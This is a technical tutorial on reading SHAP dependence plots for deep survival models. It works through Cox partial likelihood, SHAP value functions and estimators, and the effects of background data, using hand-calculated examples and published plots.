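# Reading SHAP dependence plots for deep survival models

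## What does a survival network predict, and how does SHAP divide the prediction?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. The event is often death, but it can also be the return of a cancer, the failure of a machine part or a customer cancelling a subscription. A survival network is a neural network trained on such times. It takes a patient's covariates (recorded characteristics such as age, blood values or tumour size) and predicts how soon the event is likely to happen.

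Deep survival networks can fit curved relationships and interactions that nobody specified in advance, but they have no short table of coefficients to explain a prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a popular way to explain their predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a rule for dividing a single prediction among the model's inputs. Each covariate receives a signed share, its SHAP value, and the shares add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Researchers often then draw a dependence plot for one covariate, which is a scatter plot with one point per patient, the covariate's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis.

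Reading a SHAP dependence plot requires knowing what the network predicts and how SHAP divides that prediction among the input features. This section starts with the prediction because, in survival analysis, it is less familiar than a probability or a predicted price.

### Event times, censoring and the hazard

Some patients have no recorded event time because the study ends first, or because they move away or stop coming to appointments. Their records are right-censored, meaning they give only the last day on which the patient was known not to have had the event. If a patient leaves a study alive after three years, the survival time is more than three years. An ordinary regression cannot use that information, but leaving these patients out would bias the result, since the people who live longest are the most likely to still be alive when the study ends.

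In *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*, Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019) record two things for each patient besides the covariates x. The observed time T is the event time or the censoring time, whichever came first. The indicator D is 1 if T is an event time and 0 if it is a censoring time.

The survival function S(t|x) is the probability that a patient with covariates x is event-free at time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard h(t|x) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among patients who have reached t without it. With T* for the true event time,

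h(t|x) = limit, as Δt shrinks to 0, of P(t ≤ T* < t + Δt | T* ≥ t, x) / Δt

A hazard is a rate per unit of time, so it can exceed 1 and is not itself a probability. Adding up the hazard from time 0 to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t|x), and the survival function follows from it:

S(t|x) = exp(−H(t|x))

With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, the cumulative hazard after five years is 0.5, and the chance of being event-free is exp(−0.5), about 61%.

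These two functions also let censored patients contribute to the likelihood, which measures how well a model accounts for the data. A patient who died at time T contributes h(T|x) × S(T|x), because the patient survived up to T and then died. A censored patient contributes only S(T|x). This assumes that censored patients are no sicker or healthier, given their covariates, than those who stay under observation. The assumption can fail. In their review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025) note that censoring often falls more heavily on marginalised groups, which can make predicted survival too optimistic. SHAP does not correct this bias, because it divides whatever the fitted network predicts.

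### The Cox model

Most survival networks descend from the proportional hazards model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. It splits the hazard into two factors:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(g(x)), with g(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … 

The baseline hazard h₀(t) depends only on time, so it is the same for every patient. The log-risk score g(x) depends only on the covariates. Dividing one patient's hazard by another's cancels h₀(t) and leaves the hazard ratio, exp(g(x) − g(x′)). This ratio is the same at every time t, hence the name "proportional hazards".

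Cox's device for estimating the coefficients β was the partial likelihood, which leaves the baseline hazard out altogether. At each moment when somebody has the event, one looks at the risk set, which is everyone still under observation and event-free just before that moment, and asks how probable it was that the event would fall on the patient it did fall on. For an event in patient i that probability is

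exp(g(xᵢ)) / (sum of exp(g(xⱼ)) over all patients j in the risk set)

and the partial likelihood is the product of these fractions over all the events. A small invented study with four patients makes it concrete.

| Patient | Record | Log-risk g | exp(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died in year 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 |
| 2 | lost to follow-up in year 3 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | died in year 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 4 | alive when the study ended in year 6 | −0.5 | 0.61 |

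In year 2 all four patients are at risk, and the model gives patient 1 a probability of 2.72/5.97, or 0.46, of being the one who dies. By year 5 only patients 3 and 4 remain, and the probability for patient 3 is 1.65/2.26, or 0.73. The partial likelihood is 0.46 × 0.73, about 0.33. A model that gave every patient the same log-risk would have a partial likelihood of 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125, so this model fits better. Patient 2 has no fraction of their own but still counts in the year 2 denominator. The dates affect the partial likelihood only through their order.

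Adding 10 to all four log-risks multiplies every exp(g) by exp(10), in numerators and denominators alike, so the partial likelihood is still 0.33. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a constant has been added to every score. As Kvamme and his co-authors point out, the constant only rescales the baseline hazard, which is why a Cox model has no intercept. Patient 1's log-risk of 1.0 is meaningful only in comparison with other patients' log-risks. For example, the difference of 1.5 between patients 1 and 4 corresponds to a hazard ratio of exp(1.5), about 4.5.

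Predicting a survival curve requires the baseline hazard as well as the log-risk g. The usual method, the Breslow estimator, increases the cumulative baseline hazard at each event by 1 divided by the sum of exp(g) over the risk set. In the small study, the increases are 1/5.97 in year 2 and 1/2.26 in year 5, which total 0.61. Patient 4 has an exp(g) of 0.61, so their predicted chance of being event-free after year 5 is exp(−0.61 × 0.61), or about 69%. For patient 1 it is about 19%. Adding 10 to every log-risk would divide the estimated baseline hazard by exp(10) and leave the curves unchanged.

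### From the Cox score to a network

The linear score is the weak point of the Cox model. If risk rises at both ends of a covariate's range, or if a treatment helps only some patients, the analyst has to know this and add the right terms by hand. *DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2016) replaced β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … with a neural network whose single output is g(x), and kept the rest of the model. The network is trained to minimize the negative log partial likelihood. Faraggi and Simon had tried the same approach in 1995 with one small hidden layer, and later comparisons found little gain over ordinary Cox regression. *DeepSurv* added depth and training techniques developed since then.

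Training still sees nothing except differences in log-risk. This is plainest in a version of the loss that Kvamme and his co-authors derived to make training cheaper, in which each patient i who had the event meets just one randomly chosen patient j from the risk set:

loss = log(1 + exp(g(xⱼ) − g(xᵢ))), averaged over the events

The loss is small when the patient who had the event has the higher score. Adding a constant to g does not change the loss, and a flexible network may have many equally good solutions, so training includes a penalty that discourages scores far from zero. The penalty keeps training well behaved, but it does not give a score of zero any clinical meaning.

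Katzman and colleagues tested DeepSurv on simulated patients with ten covariates, only two of which affected the risk. They scored the models by the C-index, the probability that a model ranks a random pair of patients in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. When the true log-risk was a bell-shaped function of the two covariates, the linear Cox model scored 0.507 and DeepSurv scored 0.649. When the true log-risk was linear, both scored 0.774.

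In that linear experiment, the mean squared error between predicted and true log-risk was 0.126 for DeepSurv and 20.197 for the linear Cox model, which is odd because the Cox model had exactly the right form. Part of the gap may be a harmless constant offset, but that would not explain why the Cox model's errors were largest among high-risk patients. Whatever the cause, the two models had very different scores despite having practically the same C-index. This matters for SHAP because the C-index depends only on how the scores rank patients, whereas SHAP divides up the score itself. Doubling every log-risk would leave the C-index unchanged but double every SHAP value.

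How a network was chosen is therefore relevant to its explanation. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 49 data sets and varied the criterion for choosing settings such as layer size. For deep networks and tree-based models, choosing by the integrated Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted survival probabilities, gave clearly better probabilities than choosing by the C-index, with almost no loss in ranking. Papers that introduce new survival models often choose by the C-index. A dependence plot from a network chosen that way could have the right shape but a poor vertical scale.

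### Networks without a fixed log-risk

DeepSurv assumes proportional hazards, so it cannot represent a treatment that is harmful in the first month and helpful later. Cox-Time, the main proposal of Kvamme and his co-authors, adds time as an input, h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(g(t,x)). Its output is a log-risk for a given patient at a given time, so the hazard ratio between two patients can change over time. The free constant in DeepSurv's output becomes a free function of time in Cox-Time, because adding any function of time alone to g(t,x) does not change the loss.

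*DeepHit* (Lee, Zame and colleagues, 2018) does not use the Cox form, so its network has no baseline hazard or log-risk. It divides time into intervals, and the network outputs the probability that the event falls in each one, with all the probabilities summing to 1. Subtracting the running total from 1 gives the survival function. The network can also handle several competing events, such as death from cancer and death from heart disease. Its loss combines a likelihood for censored data with a term that rewards ranking patients correctly. In comparisons by Kvamme and his co-authors, DeepHit was generally the best at ranking but poor at predicting the probabilities themselves, while Cox-Time's predicted probabilities were the most accurate overall.

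More recent designs move further from a single score. *SurvICL* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for survival data, also describes Deep Survival Machines, a network that models the survival function as a mixture of standard statistical curves. However, most earlier benchmarks concluded that the older Cox regression remains competitive. Dening and colleagues attribute this conclusion partly to the test conditions. In their own comparison, deep networks benefited from large samples but did less well when covariates outnumbered patients.

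DeepSurv gives one number per patient, the log-risk, which SHAP can divide directly. Cox-Time and DeepHit give a whole curve, so the analyst must first choose a time or a summary of the curve. This makes the log-risk of a DeepSurv-type network the natural place to start. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, identifying the log-hazard as the scale on which the effects of covariates add up.

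### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues.

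In SHAP the covariates are the employees and the prediction is the profit. Let N be the set of all d covariates, let S be any subset of them (a coalition), and let v(S) be the prediction when only the covariates in S are known. The SHAP value of covariate i is

φᵢ = sum, over every S that does not contain i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what covariate i adds to the prediction once the covariates in S are known. The first is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the covariates in S come before i when all covariates become known one at a time in random order. So the SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when covariate i becomes known, over all possible orders. With two covariates there are two orders, each with weight 1/2. With three covariates, i comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third.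 The number of coalitions S doubles with each further covariate, so for networks with many inputs, software estimates the average instead of computing it exactly.

The function v, the value function, needs a definition, because a network cannot run with half of its inputs missing. Something has to stand in for the unknown covariates, and there are two common answers. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, fills in the absent covariates from a set of reference patients, the background data, without regard to the values of the known ones. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, fills in the absent covariates from their distribution among patients who share the known values. In formulas, for a log-risk g,

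marginal: v(S) = E[ g(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ g(X) | X_S = x_S ]

where E stands for an average, x_S for this patient's known values and X for a patient at random. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation. The two give the same answer when covariates are independent, and only then can a reader ignore the choice between them.

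Once v is fixed, the Shapley value is the only formula that has all four of the following properties. Local accuracy means a patient's SHAP values sum to g(x) − E[g(X)], the patient's log-risk minus the average log-risk. Symmetry means two covariates that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The dummy property gives zero to a covariate that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its SHAP values are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, the SHAP values for an average of five networks are the average of the five networks' SHAP values.

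*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises the proof that these four properties suffice, which also shows how SHAP divides interactions. Consider a game whose value is 1 if every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise. Outsiders contribute nothing, so the dummy property gives them zero. The team members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and local accuracy they share the value equally. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, and by linearity its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. SHAP therefore splits an effect that needs two covariates to be present equally between them, whatever the reason for the interaction. The equal split follows from the rule and does not show which covariate matters more biologically.

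Sarpong and Commey's smallest example is the product f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Compared with the reference point (0, 0), the prediction is higher by 1. Neither input could have raised it alone, and each receives 1/2. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, the first input already has its final value, and the second receives the whole 1. They compute the second case with integrated gradients, a related method, and the Shapley formula gives the same result. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, but the attributions differ because they are relative to the reference, which the background data provide for SHAP values.

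The free constant in the Cox score does not affect the SHAP values. Adding a constant b to every log-risk raises v(S) by b for every coalition S, so b cancels in each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The constant changes only the base value, the average log-risk E[g(X)] to which the SHAP values are added. Two networks can therefore have very different base values even if they predict the same relative risks for all patients.

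For a linear score with independent covariates, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of covariate j is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, βⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). (They give the model's intercept as the base value, which is right only if the covariates' contributions average to zero.) On a dependence plot, these values form a straight line with slope βⱼ that crosses zero at the mean. An ordinary Cox model would give such lines, so the plot would be unnecessary.

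### An example with a known answer

A case with an interaction is more useful, and one small enough to solve by hand will serve throughout. Take a survival network with two inputs, age A and a blood biomarker B. Both are standardised, so each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other. A = 1 means a patient one standard deviation older than average. Suppose that the network's log-risk is exactly

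g = 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.4AB

Trained networks don't have formulas this simple, but this one lets us calculate the exact SHAP values by hand. The calculation needs the value v of four coalitions. With neither covariate known, v is the average log-risk, which is 0 because A and B each average 0 and, since they are independent, so does their product. With only A known, both terms containing B average 0, so v = 0.5A. With only B known, v = 0.3B. With both known, v = g.

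If age becomes known first, it changes the prediction by 0.5A. If it becomes known after the biomarker, it changes the prediction by g − 0.3B, which is 0.5A + 0.4AB. The average of the two is the marginal SHAP value of age, and the same steps give that of the biomarker:

φ_A = 0.5A + 0.2AB

φ_B = 0.3B + 0.2AB

Each covariate keeps its own term and takes half of the interaction. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) gives the general rule as a corollary. The model is written as a sum of terms for single covariates, pairs and larger groups, where each term averages to zero over any covariate in it. SHAP then divides each term equally among its covariates, so a term in three covariates gives a third to each. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives the same rule, and both papers require the covariates to be independent. With dependent covariates, this simple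 division no longer holds.

A patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5 is somewhat older than average and has a low biomarker. The log-risk is 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.55. The SHAP values are φ_A = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 and φ_B = −0.45 − 0.3 = −0.75, which sum to −0.55, as local accuracy requires with a base value of 0. Here are the contributions for each order in which the features can be added.

| Order | Change when age becomes known | Change when the biomarker becomes known | Total |
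|---|---|---|---|
| Age, then biomarker | +0.50 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| Biomarker, then age | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.20 | −0.75 | −0.55 |

The age share of 0.20 is the average of age's contributions in the two orders, +0.50 and −0.10. Age raises this patient's predicted risk in one order and lowers it in the other.

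## How are SHAP values computed for a neural network?

The two-covariate example needed only four coalition values, which were found by algebra. A trained network has no convenient formula, so software computes each v(S) by running the network. For marginal SHAP, it takes one patient from the background data, replaces the covariates in S with the values of the patient being explained, and runs the network on this hybrid record. It repeats this for every background patient and averages the log-risks. Some hybrids describe impossible patients, which becomes a serious problem when covariates are correlated.

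With d covariates there are 2^d coalitions, so with m background patients the full table takes 2^d × m network runs for each patient explained. With 100 background patients, ten covariates need about 100,000 runs, which is easy for a small network, and twenty need about 105 million. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, timed the exact routine in shap, the standard software library, with 100 background records. It took 4 seconds per explained record with 16 covariates and 9 seconds with 20, and ran out of memory with 22 on a 48 GB graphics processor.

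One exact method computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output for whole groups of coalitions at once, and splits a group only where the bounds are too loose. With 25 covariates, it took 316 seconds per record. At that speed, a dependence plot of 500 patients would take almost two days, so most analysts estimate the SHAP values.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP values are also the solution to a regression problem, and KernelSHAP is the estimator they built on this result. Each coalition is one data point. The regression tries to reproduce v(S) by adding up one number for each covariate in S:

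v(S) ≈ φ₀ + sum of φᵢ over the covariates i in S

The fit minimises the squared error, with this weight for each coalition:

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

With ten covariates, a coalition of one or nine covariates has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must match their values exactly. As a result, φ₀ equals the average log-risk, and the shares must add up to the patient's log-risk minus that average.

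For the patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5, the coalition values are 0 with nothing known, 0.5 with age known, −0.45 with the biomarker known and −0.55 with both. Setting φ_A = 0.5 and φ_B = −0.45 would fit the two single-covariate coalitions exactly, but these add up to 0.05 and the total has to be −0.55. The two coalitions have equal weights, so the regression splits the difference of −0.60 equally, adding −0.30 to each value. The result is φ_A = 0.20 and φ_B = −0.75, the same as before.

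If the regression uses every coalition, it gives the exact SHAP values for the chosen background data. By default, the shap library allows about 2,000 coalitions per patient, enough to cover every coalition of ten covariates. With more covariates, it fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions. KernelSHAP assumes nothing about the network's internal structure. Its error is almost entirely random, and Chen and colleagues report practically no bias at moderate sample sizes. They also report that it converges faster if each sampled coalition is paired with its complement.

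The software estimates each patient's SHAP values separately, so random errors scatter the points on a dependence plot up and down. Two patients of the same age can then have different SHAP values for age purely by chance, and a reader could mistake the scatter for an interaction.

Newer estimators reduce this error. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that on the order of d log⁴ d sampled coalitions are enough for KernelSHAP, compared with d log² d for LeverageSHAP, a variant that samples coalitions with different probabilities. Boetius and colleagues compared estimates with exact values on real networks and found LeverageSHAP more accurate than KernelSHAP.

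*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports the errors of two other estimators on neural networks with fewer than 30 covariates. Both fit a simple model to the sampled coalition values, then correct for what the model misses. With 40 sampled coalitions per covariate, the average squared error relative to the true values was 0.00073 for the linear version (a typical error of about 2.7%) and 0.00018 for the tree-based version (about 1.3%). In tests by Boetius and colleagues, the linear version was about as accurate as LeverageSHAP, while the tree-based version did well on some data sets and badly on others.

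Averages like these are only a rough guide to a particular plot. *ShapleyOG* (2026), which compares its new estimator with existing ones, reports that errors often differ by orders of magnitude between problems and between random seeds. A single KernelSHAP run doesn't show how large its error is, so the analyst has to repeat it to find out. On a small network with 22 covariates, Boetius and colleagues needed 346 seconds for 100 repeats at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, while their exact method took 25 seconds.

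### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's layers. It builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT, which compares the patient with a single reference patient:

1. Run the network on both patients and record the value of every unit.
2. Work backwards from the output, giving each connection a multiplier. In a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function (the curved or kinked function applied to a unit's input), it is the difference in the unit's output between the two patients divided by the difference in its input.
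3. Multiply along every route from a covariate to the output and add up the routes. The covariate's share is this total times the difference in its value between the two patients.

DeepSHAP repeats this for every background patient and averages the shares. This takes one backward pass per background patient (*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, 2025). With 100 background patients, DeepSHAP needs about 100 backward passes, while KernelSHAP at its default setting needs about 200,000 network runs.

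DeepSHAP gives the same answer every time for a given background, but that answer is usually biased. Step 2 replaces each activation function with a straight line between two points, and the calculation is exact only if the network is linear. For example, suppose a network has one unit, g = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), with a patient at (1, 1) and a reference at (0, 0). The unit's input rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. DeepSHAP therefore assigns 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. But neither covariate can raise the output above 0 alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. More computing power would not correct the error.

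### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, uses the network's slopes. Starting from a background patient z, it moves in a straight line towards the patient x and adds up how much each covariate changes the prediction along the way. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives the formula:

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂g/∂xᵢ, taken at the point tx + (1 − t)z

The average is over background patients z and over t, a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the position on the line between z and the patient being explained. With one fixed reference instead of a random z, this is integrated gradients. The network has to be differentiable, and its slopes have to be meaningful between the two patients. For a covariate coded 0 or 1, the line passes through values that no patient has.

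Part of the error is random and shrinks with more draws. In *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025) tested GradSHAP(t), a version for whole survival curves, on survival networks with 5, 25 and 50 points per line. Even a few points gave accurate results, and the method was much faster than SurvSHAP(t), which samples coalitions. However, they measured accuracy by how closely the shares added up to the prediction, and wrong shares can also add up to the prediction.

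The other part of the error does not shrink, because the average along a line differs from the Shapley value. Take g = x₁x₂² at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. On the line between these points, both covariates equal t. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂² = t², which averages 1/3. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which averages 2/3. The Shapley value uses only the corners, where each covariate has either its reference value or the patient's value. The prediction is 0 at every corner except (1, 1), so each covariate gets 1/2.

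| | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree for additive models and for plain products of different covariates. The running example has only such terms, so GradientSHAP would give the correct Shapley values given enough draws. The two methods can differ much more for max(x₁, x₂), which ReLU networks (networks built from units like the one above) produce easily. At (1, 0.9), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole prediction of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, while the Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45.

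In simulations, the differences were smaller. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated records and compared the two methods at 100 points. On the fitted networks, the methods disagreed only slightly when the true function was additive. When it contained interactions, they disagreed about as much as they would on the true function itself. The researchers concluded that users could choose whichever method was more convenient.

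Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, treat the path-based division as correct and the equal split as biased. On a credit data set, switching between them changed the ranking of covariates in 12.3% of cases, and on heart disease data it reversed the sign for cholesterol. Either division can be defended, but a plot with "SHAP value" on its axis should indicate which one it shows.

### Why the sum check is weak

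Software and papers often report that the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The meaning of this check, called local accuracy, depends on the estimator used to compute the values.

| Method | Same result on a rerun? | Error that remains with unlimited sampling | Do the shares add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | No | None | Always, because the regression forces them to |
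| DeepSHAP | Yes | Bias from the layer rules | Yes, if every layer has a suitable rule |
| GradientSHAP | No | Path gradients differ from Shapley values | Only approximately, and better with more draws |

The table is for a fixed set of background data. If the SHAP values add up to the wrong total, that is a reliable sign of a problem, usually a layer that the software handled incorrectly with DeepSHAP or too few draws with GradientSHAP. A correct total is little evidence that the individual values are accurate. KernelSHAP would give the correct total even if it used only a handful of coalitions and its values were very inaccurate.

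### What the background data change

All three estimators compare the patient with the background data, so changing the background changes the right answer. Suppose that the background patients in the running example have a mean biomarker value of 1 instead of 0, while their mean age is still 0 and the two are still independent. With nothing known, the average log-risk is now 0.3. With age known it is 0.9A + 0.3, with the biomarker known it is 0.3B, and with both known it is g as before. Age adds 0.9A if it becomes known first and 0.5A + 0.4AB if it becomes known second, so

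φ_A = 0.7A + 0.2AB

Age's old SHAP value was 0.5A + 0.2AB. For patients with an average biomarker, the slope of age's dependence plot rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the network and the plotted patients are the same. For the patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5, age's SHAP value doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 and the biomarker's goes from −0.75 to −1.25. These values and the base value still sum to the network's output because the base value has risen to 0.3. The slope changes because age and the biomarker interact, so that age has a larger effect in this network when the biomarker is high.

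SHAP values computed against a background of one clinic's patients, or only of those who died, therefore explain risk relative to that group, not the whole cohort. Chen and colleagues give the example of using a background of older men to explain a man's risk relative to other older men. They also show that a single all-zero reference can give arbitrary results. In a linear model, being male had an attribution of 0 when men were coded as 0 and −10 when men were coded as 1, although the two versions made identical predictions.

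*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends balancing the background data between outcome classes when one class is rare. In a survival study, balancing would over-represent patients who had the event, so a SHAP value of zero would no longer refer to the average patient in the cohort.

Even a background drawn at random from the right population introduces some error. With a background of 100 patients, the mean biomarker value typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1, which changes the slope for age by about 0.02. Every point on the plot uses the same background, so this error tilts or shifts the whole cloud, and a plot that looks smooth can still be slightly wrong.

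*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much DeepSHAP values vary with the choice of background patients, using a network that predicted death in intensive care. For each background size, the study drew 100 random sets of patients and explained 13,476 admissions with each set. The variance of age's SHAP value, summed over the admissions, was 153 with 100 background patients, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Per admission, that is a standard deviation of about 0.11 in predicted probability with 100 patients and 0.03 with 1,000. The importance ranking of the covariates also varied, mostly in the middle.

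The shap documentation suggested that a background of 100 patients was enough. Yuan and colleagues advise using as many as computing resources allow, since the computation grows only in proportion to the number of patients. Using more patients reduces random error but cannot correct a background drawn from the wrong population.

### Mistakes in the set-up

The code around the estimator can also produce wrong SHAP values, and a common cause is leaving dropout on. Dropout switches off random units during training. If it stays on during the explanation, the network gives a different log-risk each time it runs on the same patient, and KernelSHAP attributes this noise to the covariates. The SHAP values still add up, but to the noisy log-risk from that run, so the sum check should use a prediction made separately with dropout off.

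Batch normalisation causes a similar problem in training mode. It rescales a layer's values using averages over the patients processed together, so a patient's prediction depends on which other records are in the batch. In PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, switching the network to evaluation mode turns off both behaviours.

The background data also need the same preprocessing as the training data. If the network learned from standardised ages and the background contains ages in years, every hybrid record mixes the two scales. KernelSHAP has a penalty setting that can force small SHAP values to exactly zero. On a dependence plot, these can appear as a row of points on the zero line, which a reader could mistake for a group of patients in whom the covariate has no effect.

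## What does a point on a dependence plot mean, and which sign is harmful?

Computing SHAP values for a group of patients gives a table with one row per patient and one column per covariate. A dependence plot shows one column of this table plotted against the covariate's own values, with one dot per patient. In the running example, the patient with A = 1 and B = −1.5 has SHAP values of 0.20 for age and −0.75 for the biomarker, so this patient appears at (1, 0.20) on the age plot and at (−1.5, −0.75) on the biomarker plot. Each plot shows only one covariate's share of the prediction.

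### What the plot draws

Most published dependence plots are made with the shap library, and its documentation page *scatter plot* describes their parts. Besides the dots, a light grey histogram along the bottom shows how many patients have each value.

Two patients of the same age can have different SHAP values for age. Someone with A = 1 and a biomarker of +1.5 is at (1, 0.80), well above the patient at (1, 0.20), because age and the biomarker interact in this network. Interaction colouring is meant to trace this vertical spread to a second covariate.

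For covariates with few distinct values, the software can add jitter, a small random sideways shift that stops the dots from covering each other. It can also hide the most extreme 1% of values at each end without changing the SHAP values. Many papers instead print a beeswarm plot, which shows the same SHAP values on one axis and the covariate's value as a colour.

The histogram matters as much as the dots. A survival network learns little about ages with few patients in the training data, so its predictions there depend largely on its design. Beyond the data, a ReLU network's predictions tend to continue in a straight line, while those of a decision-tree model stay flat after its last split. A steep climb or a plateau at the edge of a plot may therefore come from the type of model.

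The histogram can also make the data look richer than they are. It counts the patients being explained, who may not be the patients the network learned from, and it doesn't show events, which provide much of the information in survival data. For example, in *Mortality prediction in patients with acute myocardial infarction and prior ischemic stroke* (Han, Muladili and colleagues, 2026), 66 of 543 patients died. If those 543 patients were split by age into ten equal groups, the groups would average fewer than seven deaths each. The patients who died were ten years older on average than the others, so the youngest groups probably had almost no deaths.

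### What zero means

The zero line represents the average prediction over the background data, so a SHAP value of zero for age means that knowing the patient's age does not, on balance, change the prediction. It does not mean that the patient has no risk or that their total risk is average. In the running example, a patient with A = 0 and B = 2 has a SHAP value of exactly 0 for age but a log-risk of 0.6, all from the biomarker.

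A negative value doesn't make a covariate protective either. Suppose a network's log-risk is 0.5A², where A is standardized age, so risk is lowest at the average age and rises in both directions. The average of A² is 1, so the SHAP value is 0.5(A² − 1). The curve is at −0.5 at the average age and crosses zero one standard deviation either side of it. These crossings only mark the ages where age's contribution equals its average over the background.

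The zero crossing therefore depends on the background data. For a linear score with independent covariates, it is always at the background mean, so a hospital that used only patients over 70 as its background would find the "turning point" for age somewhere in the late seventies, even with the same model.

Another problem with the average is that it may not match any actual patient, as Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*. They studied models that predict a survival time, where a few very long predictions can pull up the mean. If nine patients have a predicted survival of 2 years and one has 22 years, the mean is 4 years, and nine of the ten patients have SHAP values that add up to a negative number. Their alternative, median-SHAP, replaces averages with medians in the value function, so that each patient is compared with one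 in the middle of the cohort. In a study of 500 heart attack patients, that middle patient was a 59-year-old with a body mass index of 29.3, a heart rate of 117 and congestive heart failure.

The evidence for median-SHAP is modest. The researchers trained a second model to classify patients as above or below the median prediction, then checked which method's attributions were closer to that model's SHAP values. Median-SHAP was closer for age, body mass index and heart rate but further away for heart failure, and the benchmark favours it because it is defined by the median. Median-SHAP also gives up the linearity property. Still, the objection to the mean is fair, especially for predicted survival times, which are usually more skewed than log-risk.

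### Reading a published plot

*Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions* (Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues, 2021) contains an early and clear set of survival dependence plots, based on the records of 36,658 Dutch women who had surgery for non-metastatic breast cancer diagnosed between 2005 and 2008. An ordinary Cox model reached a C-index of about 0.63, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 0.73. Both models predict a log-risk, so their plots read the same way as those of a DeepSurv-type network, even though neither model is a neural network.

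The plot for age puts age at diagnosis on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value, in units of log-risk, on the vertical axis. Each woman in a randomly chosen test set has one dot for each model. The Cox dots lie on a straight line that rises by about 0.54 for every ten years, because the model's hazard ratio for one year of age was 1.055 and the natural logarithm of 1.055 is 0.054. The XGBoost dots form a curved band with vertical spread, because trees can represent interactions and this Cox model could not.

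The Cox line crossed zero at about 58 years and the XGBoost band at about 65. The researchers described these as turning points at which age switches from favouring a low risk of death to favouring a high one. But the Cox line has the same slope at 40 as at 80, so no age is a turning point in the risk. Its crossing reflects the average age of the background patients, and the mean age in the whole cohort was 60.

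The XGBoost crossing is a little more informative. Suppose age contributes 0, 0 and 1 to the log-risk of three patients aged 50, 60 and 70, with a straight rise between 60 and 70. The average contribution is 0.33, which the curve reaches at about 63. So when risk accelerates with age, the oldest patients pull the average up and the crossing falls above the mean age. A crossing at 65 in a cohort with a mean age of 60 fits that pattern, but the rise may begin earlier, at the bend in the band rather than at the zero line.

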